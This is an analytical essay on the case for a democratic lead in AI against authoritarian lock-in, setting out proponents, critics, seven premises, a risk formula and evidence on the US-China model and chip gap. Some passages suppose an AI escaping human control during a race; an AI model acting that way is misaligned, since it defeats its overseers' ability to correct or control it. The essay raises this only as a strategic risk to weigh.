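# The case for a democratic lead in AI as a guard against lasting authoritarian rule: its premises and how strong they are

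## Who argues for a democratic lead in AI, and why

Proponents of a democratic lead in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the United States and other democracies should develop the most capable AI systems before any authoritarian state does, and should stay ahead afterwards. They fear that an autocracy in the lead could use AI to make its rule at home permanent and to dictate terms to the rest of the world. They nearly always mean China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), since China is the only country besides the United States with companies close to the front of the field. Executives of AI companies, members of an official US commission and independent writers have made the case since 2024. They use it to defend policies, above all the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

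### Terms

*Powerful AI* means AI that matches or beats top human experts at most intellectual work and that its owner can run in very many copies. The term comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Superintelligence* is more advanced still, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Official documents often instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers more loosely to AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Developers need *compute*, meaning chips and computing time, to train and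 run any of these systems.

A *lead* is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. *Lock-in* means that a state of affairs, here a regime or its values, becomes so stable that it lasts indefinitely. Proponents often conflate the last two, but a government could lock in its rule over its own people without gaining any power over its neighbours.

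### How the argument developed

The wish to win at AI is older than the fear of a permanent dictatorship. In its *Final Report* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, offered a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The most forceful statement of the newer fear is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since founded an AI investment fund. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could push a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as large an advantage as a technological gap of 20 to 30 years gave the US-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, when it lost 292 dead against Iraqi losses that he puts at 20,000 to 50,000. If AI improved fast enough, he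 thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with a lead in superintelligence could impose his will on other countries. At home, the dictator could replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders or join a coup, with machines programmed to obey. Aschenbrenner writes that this kind of dictatorship might never end, though all past ones did. He therefore asks the US government to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. He wants American AI companies to guard their secrets against Chinese theft, build their largest computing centres in the United States and work with the military and the intelligence agencies. He also wants the democracies to aim for a lead of about two years, because with a lead of only two months nobody would dare to slow down and check that the systems were safe.

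Four months later, Amodei reached a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a more hopeful essay that is mostly about curing disease and ending poverty. He is less optimistic about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats already rely on. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", a name he credits in a note to a then-forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits. The best outcome he can imagine is an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed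 to have won for good.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want different things from a victory. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of dangerous AI. That would protect other countries from the CCP but leave the Chinese population under its rule. Amodei wants the coalition to promote democracy and prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries as well, which is a far larger undertaking.

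In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, gave the argument official backing. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked for multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a priority rating from the defense secretary that would put the project's suppliers ahead of other customers. Their reasoning is more conventional than Aschenbrenner's. They write that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power its way and collect the economic gains far into the century, and their recommendation on AGI doesn't mention a permanent dictatorship.

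Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the programme, came closer to that theme in an interview with Axios (2025). When the reporter asked how the commission had weighed the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He granted that there were risks to confront along the way, but most of his answer was about who should own the technology rather than whether anyone could control it.

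By January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for his company's own products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay is darker than his earlier one and joins two fears that the earlier one only touched on. Autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people will be. Powerful AI would remove those limits. A country without comparable AI could also hardly defend itself against one that has it. Together, Amodei writes, these raise the prospect of a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

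Amodei worries most about the CCP, and next about democracies with strong AI, which he ranks ahead of AI companies, including his own, and other undemocratic states with large data centres. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and to sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He also wants them to forbid their own governments to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and he would treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity. He adds that several powers might each have powerful AI and be unable to conquer the others, yet still hold down their own populations indefinitely, a possibility that talk of winning tends to obscure.

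Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turned this into a policy programme, built around two imagined futures. In one, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and the CCP uses near-frontier AI for repression, hacking and military power while selling cheap systems abroad. To reach the better future, Anthropic asks the US government to close the loopholes that still let Chinese companies get American computing power, stop those companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects them to go better from a position of strength.

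### Dominating, setting the rules, or not being dominated

These writers agree on the policy more than on the danger, and the danger comes in versions that need very different amounts of proof.

In the strong version of the argument, whoever controls the most capable AI when control of it matters most can dominate the world. Aschenbrenner holds this position, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. In the paper's reconstruction, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses this advantage to develop new weapons, with which it can disarm everyone else or threaten to. The paper points out that the leader must also be able to control its own superintelligence, a condition proponents tend to pass over quickly. Anyone who doubts that it can ends up with what the paper calls the extinction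 doctrine, in which the AI escapes human control and no country wins. People who expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power reject the strong version.

In a weaker version of the argument, the leader sets rules and norms rather than conquering anybody. Its companies supply the systems that other countries use, its practices become the standard, and its government has the most say in what AI may do. Anthropic argues in these terms in a 2026 paper and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins conclusively. This version is easier to believe, since it does not depend on an explosive speed-up in AI research. The potential loss is also smaller, because a country can contest a bad technical standard or a dominant supplier for decades, and sometimes win. But in the same paper Anthropic also makes two claims that are closer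 to the strong version. It predicts that an advantage in compute will compound into a durable lead in AI, and it calls an overwhelming US advantage a deterrent to aggression.

The defensive version of the argument is only that democracies should not be dominated. Amodei wrote in 2024 of the need to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians", and he argues in the later essay that only defenders with comparable AI will be able to stop AI-made weapons and cyberattacks. By itself, this is an argument for keeping up rather than leading, since two sides with equal AI might deter each other, as two sides with nuclear weapons have done. Amodei fears that such a balance would not hold, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a side that gets slightly ahead may keep pulling further ahead. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both say that a close race is the most dangerous kind, since companies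 and governments on each side will drop precautions for fear of the other. Amodei's reply relies on the central assumption of the strong version, that a small lead can become a runaway advantage, so a reader who rejects that assumption has less reason to favour a lead over parity. The argument about close races does not need that assumption, but it does need evidence that the leading side would use its lead to take more precautions.

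### For the nation or for the world

Proponents also differ over who is supposed to benefit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues from national interest that AI brings power and wealth, which the United States should have rather than its rival. This argument doesn't depend on how well Americans would behave after winning. It therefore gives a citizen of Brazil or Indonesia no particular reason to hope for an American victory, and a Chinese official could make the same argument for China.

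The moral argument for a democratic lead is that the whole world, including the Chinese, is better off if a democracy wins. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Aschenbrenner's defence of the moral argument is the most interesting because it does not assume that democracies have the right values, and he says he does not know what those are. He prefers democracy because elections, open criticism and competition between ways of life allow a society to find and correct its mistakes, while a locked-in dictator would fix one set of beliefs in place, including the mistaken ones. This is a better argument than national pride, but it works only if the democratic winner keeps its means of correction working while holding more power than any government has held before.

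In practice, advocates don't always distinguish a lead for one country from a lead for an alliance. Anthropic switches between "America" and "democracies" within a paragraph, and Aschenbrenner does the same with "the free world" and "the United States". Allies who depend on American chips and models might be the first to notice the difference.

### Opponents, and who sells what

Some critics accept that AI may become extremely powerful but think racing for it is a mistake. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calls Amodei's entente a "suicide race", arguing that nobody knows how to control what the winner would build. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues fear an unshakable AI-driven totalitarian regime but also warn that a headlong rush would probably end in loss of control. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue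 that racing to superintelligence would undermine America's security.

Others doubt the way the race is described. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely finds "threadbare evidence" behind the commission's call for a crash programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race "the most dangerous fiction", though he grants that a lasting advantage could become possible at some stage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that talk of AGI and American dominance makes the industry's present course look inevitable. A contributor to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares the rhetoric around AGI, especially the forecasts of "prophetic technologists", to religious prophecy of the end times.

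Several of the main proponents have money at stake. Anthropic sells AI models, and each of its three requests in 2026 would help its business. The first would hold back Chinese competitors, the second would protect its models from being imitated cheaply, and the third would widen its market. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners behind the Manhattan Project proposal, was then a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the US military. Karp has co-written a book urging the software industry to join an AI arms race on behalf of the United States and its allies. Well before any of these efforts, a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AI and China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold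 Washington an AI race*.

Tegmark notes that tobacco and oil companies also came up with inventive reasons why governments should leave them alone. The comparison fits some proponents of a democratic lead better than it fits Amodei, who asks for legal limits on what governments may do with AI and for close scrutiny of companies like his, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position. Chipmakers that want to keep selling to China also have a commercial reason to consider the case for a democratic lead overblown.

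## The argument set out premise by premise

Proponents often compress the case for a democratic lead into one thought, that China must not get there first. The full argument needs several separate claims about technology, war and the behaviour of governments, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. Let the *winner* be whoever controls the most capable AI at the time when control of it matters most. The word does not imply a finish line. The argument then has seven premises:

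1. An autocracy could be the winner.
2. The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
3. An autocratic winner would make repression at home permanent.
4. An autocratic winner would impose its terms on other countries.
5. A democratic winner would act differently.
6. By pursuing a lead, democracies can keep an autocracy from winning and doing these things.
7. Pursuing a lead adds less risk than it removes.

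If all seven are true, democracies have a strong reason to pursue a lead in AI.

### What the conclusion loses without each premise

The premises describe two dangers, worldwide domination by an autocracy and permanent repression at home. Domination requires premises 1, 2 and 4 together, because the autocracy would have to win and gain an advantage decisive enough to force its terms on countries that could otherwise refuse them. Permanent repression needs separate treatment because it requires far less, since a government can turn AI on its own citizens without winning. Anthropic also separates the two dangers. When it announced its 2026 paper, the company wrote that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on a scale never seen before, "and even to alter the balance of power among nations".

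The argument would lose its urgency if no autocracy could win, because democracies would stay ahead without special effort and could use the time to be careful. How believable premise 1 is depends partly on what counts as winning. In the bad scenario in Anthropic's paper, Chinese companies are close behind American ones rather than ahead of them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical newsletter article, notes that the paper labels this neck-and-neck race "authoritarian AI leadership". If drawing level counts as winning, premise 1 is much easier to believe, but premise 2 is much harder, because a country that is merely level has no advantage over its rival.

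Without premise 2, there may be no race, strictly speaking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a goal that ends it, and that countries do not race for gross domestic product. If the leader's advantage is not decisive, the countries behind it can resist together and may catch up later. Democracies might still want to be ahead for trade, technical standards or defence. But they would no longer be trying to avoid an irreversible loss, so they should accept much less danger to stay in front.

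Premise 3 lets proponents say they are also acting for the people of China. If it is false, the threat to other countries remains. Even if it is true, a democratic lead helps the people of China only if the leading countries intervene on their behalf or keep the technology from the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner, who would promise China non-interference, gives up most of this benefit. By contrast, the threat to other countries depends on premise 4. If an autocratic winner would be content to rule its own population, other countries lose little by coming second.

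Without premise 5, the argument is only a preference for one's own side. If a democracy would dominate the world just as a dictatorship would, the only reason it can offer for winning is its national interest. The premise could fail even if voters never wanted it to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States.

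Premise 6 depends on several unstated steps, and Rendall and his co-authors identify three of them in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States must reach superintelligence before China starts a preventive war, one launched because the attacker expects to be weaker later. It must then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. It must also care about safety rules, and they doubt that the Trump administration does. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of an attack. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wants to offer China a deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. His plan still works only if the offer comes early enough and Beijing believes it. If any of these steps fails, a lead will not prevent an autocratic victory, even if such a victory would be as dangerous as proponents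 say.

Premise 7 can be false even if the other six are true. A lead might keep an autocracy from winning and still not be worth pursuing, if the rush to gain it made war or a loss of control over AI more likely than the dictatorship the lead prevented.

### Two published breakdowns

Opponents of racing have also published breakdowns of the argument, but they divide it into different premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as making most decisions about AI with the aim of reaching AGI first. A country that races avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. They write that people who recommend racing assume that somebody can build AGI soon, and that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of racing also assume that a nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage, and that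 some other country is racing or is likely to start.

The assumption about timing is a useful addition because the seven premises leave it implicit. If AGI were 50 years away, nobody would need to hurry. The assumption about rivals is narrower than premise 1. A country can win without racing, for instance by stealing the leader's models, or race with no chance of winning. Evidence that China is not racing therefore counts more against the claim that a rival is already racing than against the claim that an autocracy could win.

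Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game between two countries to show why the assumption of a decisive advantage matters. On the proponents' view, a country gets 4 units if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The values only rank the outcomes, but the ranking could easily change. When they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, to reflect doubts about the decisive advantage, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. It still does better to race against a rival that races, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

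This breakdown mostly leaves out how the winner would behave. The paper mentions the fear that an authoritarian state would abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian control across the world. As an example, it quotes an essay from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in AI, which calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The paper also notes that a moral case for an American victory would need the further claim that liberal democracies are much less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. It sets the moral case aside because the case from national self-interest assumes less, and it holds that its objections defeat both. That is a fair way to argue against racing, but it doesn't test premise 5, the premise that makes this an argument about democracy.

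Mateusz, who writes for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, divides the argument into four theses in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025):

- It is possible in theory to develop AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to be the first to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
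- Trying to get it is the best bet for making American values prevail, even after rivals or allies react.

Mateusz complains that people usually argue about the best bet and take the rest for granted. Separating what is possible in theory from what is achievable in practice exposes a weakness in premise 2, which is easy to accept about a distant superintelligence but much harder to accept about the AI of the next few years. The best-bet thesis is also more demanding than premise 7, because a lead could remove more risk than it adds and still be worse than a treaty that removed the same risk with fewer drawbacks. To conclude that democracies *should* pursue a lead, and not merely that a lead beats doing nothing, proponents must compare it with the alternatives.

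However, all four theses are about the United States. None of them covers whether China could win, or what China would do if it did. The thesis that American dominance would be good also doesn't specify the alternative, which matters a great deal because many people who would prefer an American hegemon to a Chinese one would prefer no hegemon at all. Mateusz himself notes that the thesis doesn't specify who American dominance would be good for.

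Mateusz describes three possible outcomes if the United States races for a decisive advantage that turns out to be out of reach. Research might stall after producing some valuable inventions. The United States and China might instead advance together into a standoff like the Cold War, in which both sides have AI and a proxy war could spread. Or the United States might get ahead, but only far enough to bargain harder, hack Chinese AI projects, or win a war at heavy cost. Mateusz doubts that it would attack, since it did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and he concludes that a lead it is unwilling to use is pointless.

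That goes too far, because a country with better AI can defend itself better against cyberattacks and new weapons without attacking anyone, which is all the defensive version of the argument requires. His examples do count against the strong version, in which the leader stops every rival's AI programme by force or threat. If a country would not use force when it had the chance, its threats may not work.

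Neither breakdown gives a figure for any of the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a single risk, in a mathematical model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each state's choice depends on how far one is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain the technology is. Both states race if they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause if they fear catastrophe enough. In between, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a mutual pause stable even when states are somewhat less afraid of losing control.

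The model shows how easily the best choice changes with the assumptions, but a state in it suffers the same loss whether a democracy or an autocracy defeats it. The model can therefore help to predict when states would race, but not to judge whether the rest of the world should hope that one of them wins. These critics are also not independent of each other. Leonard Dung is an author of this paper and of both papers against racing discussed above, and two of his co-authors on this paper belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

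### A formula for the worldwide danger

A short formula can include the difference between winners. It covers only the danger that one government imposes lasting rule on the rest of the world:

reduction in lock-in risk = q × d × s × (uA − uD)

- q is how far the policy cuts the chance that an autocracy wins (premises 1 and 6).
- d is the chance that winning is decisive (premise 2).
- s is the chance that the result lasts.
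- uA is the chance that an autocratic winner would impose lasting rule on others if it could (premise 4).
- uD is the same chance for a democratic winner (premise 5).

The formula subtracts the chance that a winning democracy would impose lasting rule, because a democracy wins whenever the policy stops an autocracy from winning. If that chance were as high as an autocracy's, the policy would not reduce the overall risk of lasting rule, however well it worked. The chance that an autocracy wins without the policy does not appear in the formula, but it limits q, because a policy cannot cut a 10 percent chance by 20 percentage points.

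The factor s has no premise of its own because proponents usually build permanence into their description of the danger. It deserves separate attention because empires that seemed unshakeable have fallen and, as Amadori and colleagues remark, a state that wins the race may not be able to remain internally stable.

The numbers below are illustrations. They show how the formula works and are not estimates of anything.

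| Illustration | q | d | s | uA − uD | Reduction in lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.8 percentage points |
| Moderate, with a worse democratic winner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.9 percentage points |
| Alarmed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | about 20 percentage points |

In the moderate case, the policy has about a 1 in 55 chance of preventing a lasting dictatorship. People buy insurance against much smaller chances of much smaller losses, but whether this benefit is enough depends on the downsides of a lead. Raising the chance that a democratic winner would impose lasting rule from 0.2 to 0.5 halves the benefit, even though the autocracy is as dangerous as before.

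The reduction in the alarmed case is 11 times as large as in the moderate one, though none of its factors is even three times as large. Two people can therefore disagree only moderately about each premise and still be far apart on the conclusion. Probabilities also compound within a single factor. The strong version of the argument requires a runaway lead in AI, then decisive weapons, then the ability to disarm every rival with them. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, given that the previous one succeeds, should put d at only 0.34.

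### Which factors matter most

Halving any factor halves the product, whether everyone agrees about that factor or it is almost pure guesswork. The formula alone therefore doesn't show which premise the argument depends on most. Three tests can help identify it.

Informed people can reasonably disagree about some premises more than others. Suppose their estimates of d run from 0.05 to 0.8, because some expect a lead of months to be decisive and others doubt that any realistic lead would be. The reduction in risk then varies 16-fold. If their estimates of uA run only from 0.6 to 0.9, and uD is 0.2, the reduction varies by a factor of less than two. More research on d would then do more to settle the argument than more research on the intentions of autocrats, even though the conclusion depends on both.

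Another test is whether policy can change the factor. Advocates of a lead concentrate on q, but laws and institutions in democracies can also lower uD. In the moderate case, a policy that cuts an autocracy's chance of winning from 40 to 20 percent lowers the total risk that any winner imposes lasting rule from 6.6 to 4.8 percent, which is the 1.8 points in the table. If democracies also halved the chance that their own side would abuse a victory, from 0.2 to 0.1, the total would fall to 3.6 percent. In this illustration, domestic safeguards add two-thirds as much protection as the lead. The formula leaves out most of that gain because it counts only the victories that the policy takes from an autocracy, whereas safeguards help whenever a democracy wins.

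The remaining test is whether a factor that makes a lead more valuable also makes it more dangerous to pursue. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this test to the decisive advantage. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage, and describe the dangers that would follow. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. And the extremely rapid progress that could produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the AI.

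A higher d therefore makes winning more valuable and racing more dangerous. The dangers need not grow as fast as the benefits, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But a consistent argument must use the same d when counting the harms a lead would prevent and those it might cause. A higher uA, meaning a more ruthless autocracy, makes defeating that autocracy more valuable without making AI harder to control.

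The factors may also depend on one another, so changing one may mean changing others. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who control it the same advantage over their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. A higher estimate of d is therefore a reason to consider a higher uD. If uD in the alarmed case rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reduction falls from about 20 percentage points to about 10.

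The policy can also change factors other than q. If an American effort persuades China that it must race as well, q will be smaller than it looked on the assumption that China would not react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this reaction is likely. A race may also raise d, because a small lead matters more when AI improves faster. In the moderate case, where an autocracy's chance of winning again falls from 40 to 20 percent, suppose the race raises the chance that winning is decisive from 0.3 to 0.4. The total risk of lasting rule then falls only from 6.6 to 6.4 percent, so the policy loses nearly all of its benefit.

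How strongly this objection applies depends on the policy. A crash programme to build superintelligence speeds up the leader, while restrictions on chip sales can slow a rival without speeding up American companies. But effective restrictions still widen the gap, which makes a democratic victory more likely to be decisive. It then matters more how a democratic winner would behave.

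## Could an autocracy reach powerful AI first?

China's best public AI models are a few months behind the best American ones. Its supply of advanced chips is several times smaller than that of the United States, and it isn't clear that its government wants to be first. China could therefore stay close for years without taking the lead.

Proponents rarely discuss autocracies other than China, since none of them has companies near the frontier. The Gulf monarchies can buy some of what they lack. In 2025 the US government planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that these had half the processing power of all the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make in China that year. But the US government can cut off a country's supply of American chips as soon as it sees that country as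 a rival.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anybody can download and run it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

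*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many tests. The gap is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

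Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has a reason to prefer a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

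The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. At the time, Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the new Chinese model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, and judged that the gap had broadly held.

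Public tests may understate how far trailing developers lag, because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Even so, China has stayed close behind for two years. It has not caught up, though RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that it probably would that year.

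All these figures describe models that companies have released, or at least let outsiders test. The lead that matters for the argument is between the best models on each side, including those that a company uses only internally:

true lead = measured gap + American holding time − Chinese holding time

The holding time is how long a company has a given capability before it shows up in the measurements. Anthropic, for instance, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so a method like Raschka's would not count it. If American companies hold models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, a measured gap of three months means an actual gap of seven. The measured gap could also be too large. Anthropic writes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, so the best open-weight model may no longer be the best Chinese one. Outsiders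 don't know either country's holding time, and when progress is fast, an error of a few months is as large as the gap itself.

### Chips

Chips are China's main weakness. Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. These figures come from McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep US export controls. They are from his generous case for Huawei, which assumes that the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei produces under 3 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

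An independent estimate by Epoch AI reaches nearly the same result for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. On paper, each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Measured in H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, which would make McGuire's extreme assumption about volume roughly right.

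But much of that production depended on foreign parts. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use a slower kind. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will produce in 2028.

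Huawei's chips may also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, tried to train a successor on Huawei chips and, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. There have been signs of progress since then. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

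Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States, because Google and Amazon also make their own chips and Chinese companies own many American ones. The gap is smaller in the stock of chips already in place than in a year's production. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

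Anthropic's projection of an elevenfold American advantage if controls tighten comes from a source it identifies only as "one study". The figure is plausible and not extreme. The think tank IFP, which argues for strict controls, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the number format the chips use for arithmetic. This range is much higher than Anthropic's figure partly because it covers only one year's chips, while China can also use its older ones.

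The size of the gap depends partly on US export policy. Since October 2022 the US has banned sales to China of its most capable AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip it had previously permitted. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains that a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal for H200 licences with case-by-case review. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold.

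### Energy, talent, data, money and algorithms

China is stronger in the other inputs to AI than in chips. McGuire writes that it equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. Anthropic also concedes that China has the talent, data and cheap energy. If China had plenty of chips, it would face few other physical obstacles to building powerful AI.

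American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies cannot get the chips to put in their data centres. If so, the spending gap is largely a result of the chip gap, not a separate American advantage, and some of it would disappear if Chinese companies could get the chips.

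Commentators disagree about whether a shortage of chips makes Chinese researchers more inventive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers turned to models that need less compute and suggests that tighter constraints may have made openly available models more valuable to them. Anthropic counters that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* denies that Chinese models are more efficient than American ones. It adds that people who think scarcity is good for China never propose it for American companies. That last point is fair but not decisive, since scarcity could slow China overall and still push its researchers towards methods that become valuable later.

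### From compute to months

A gap in compute translates only roughly into a gap in time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result in language models halves about every 8 months. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival's current model once the requirement has fallen tenfold:

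months behind = halving time × log₂(compute ratio)

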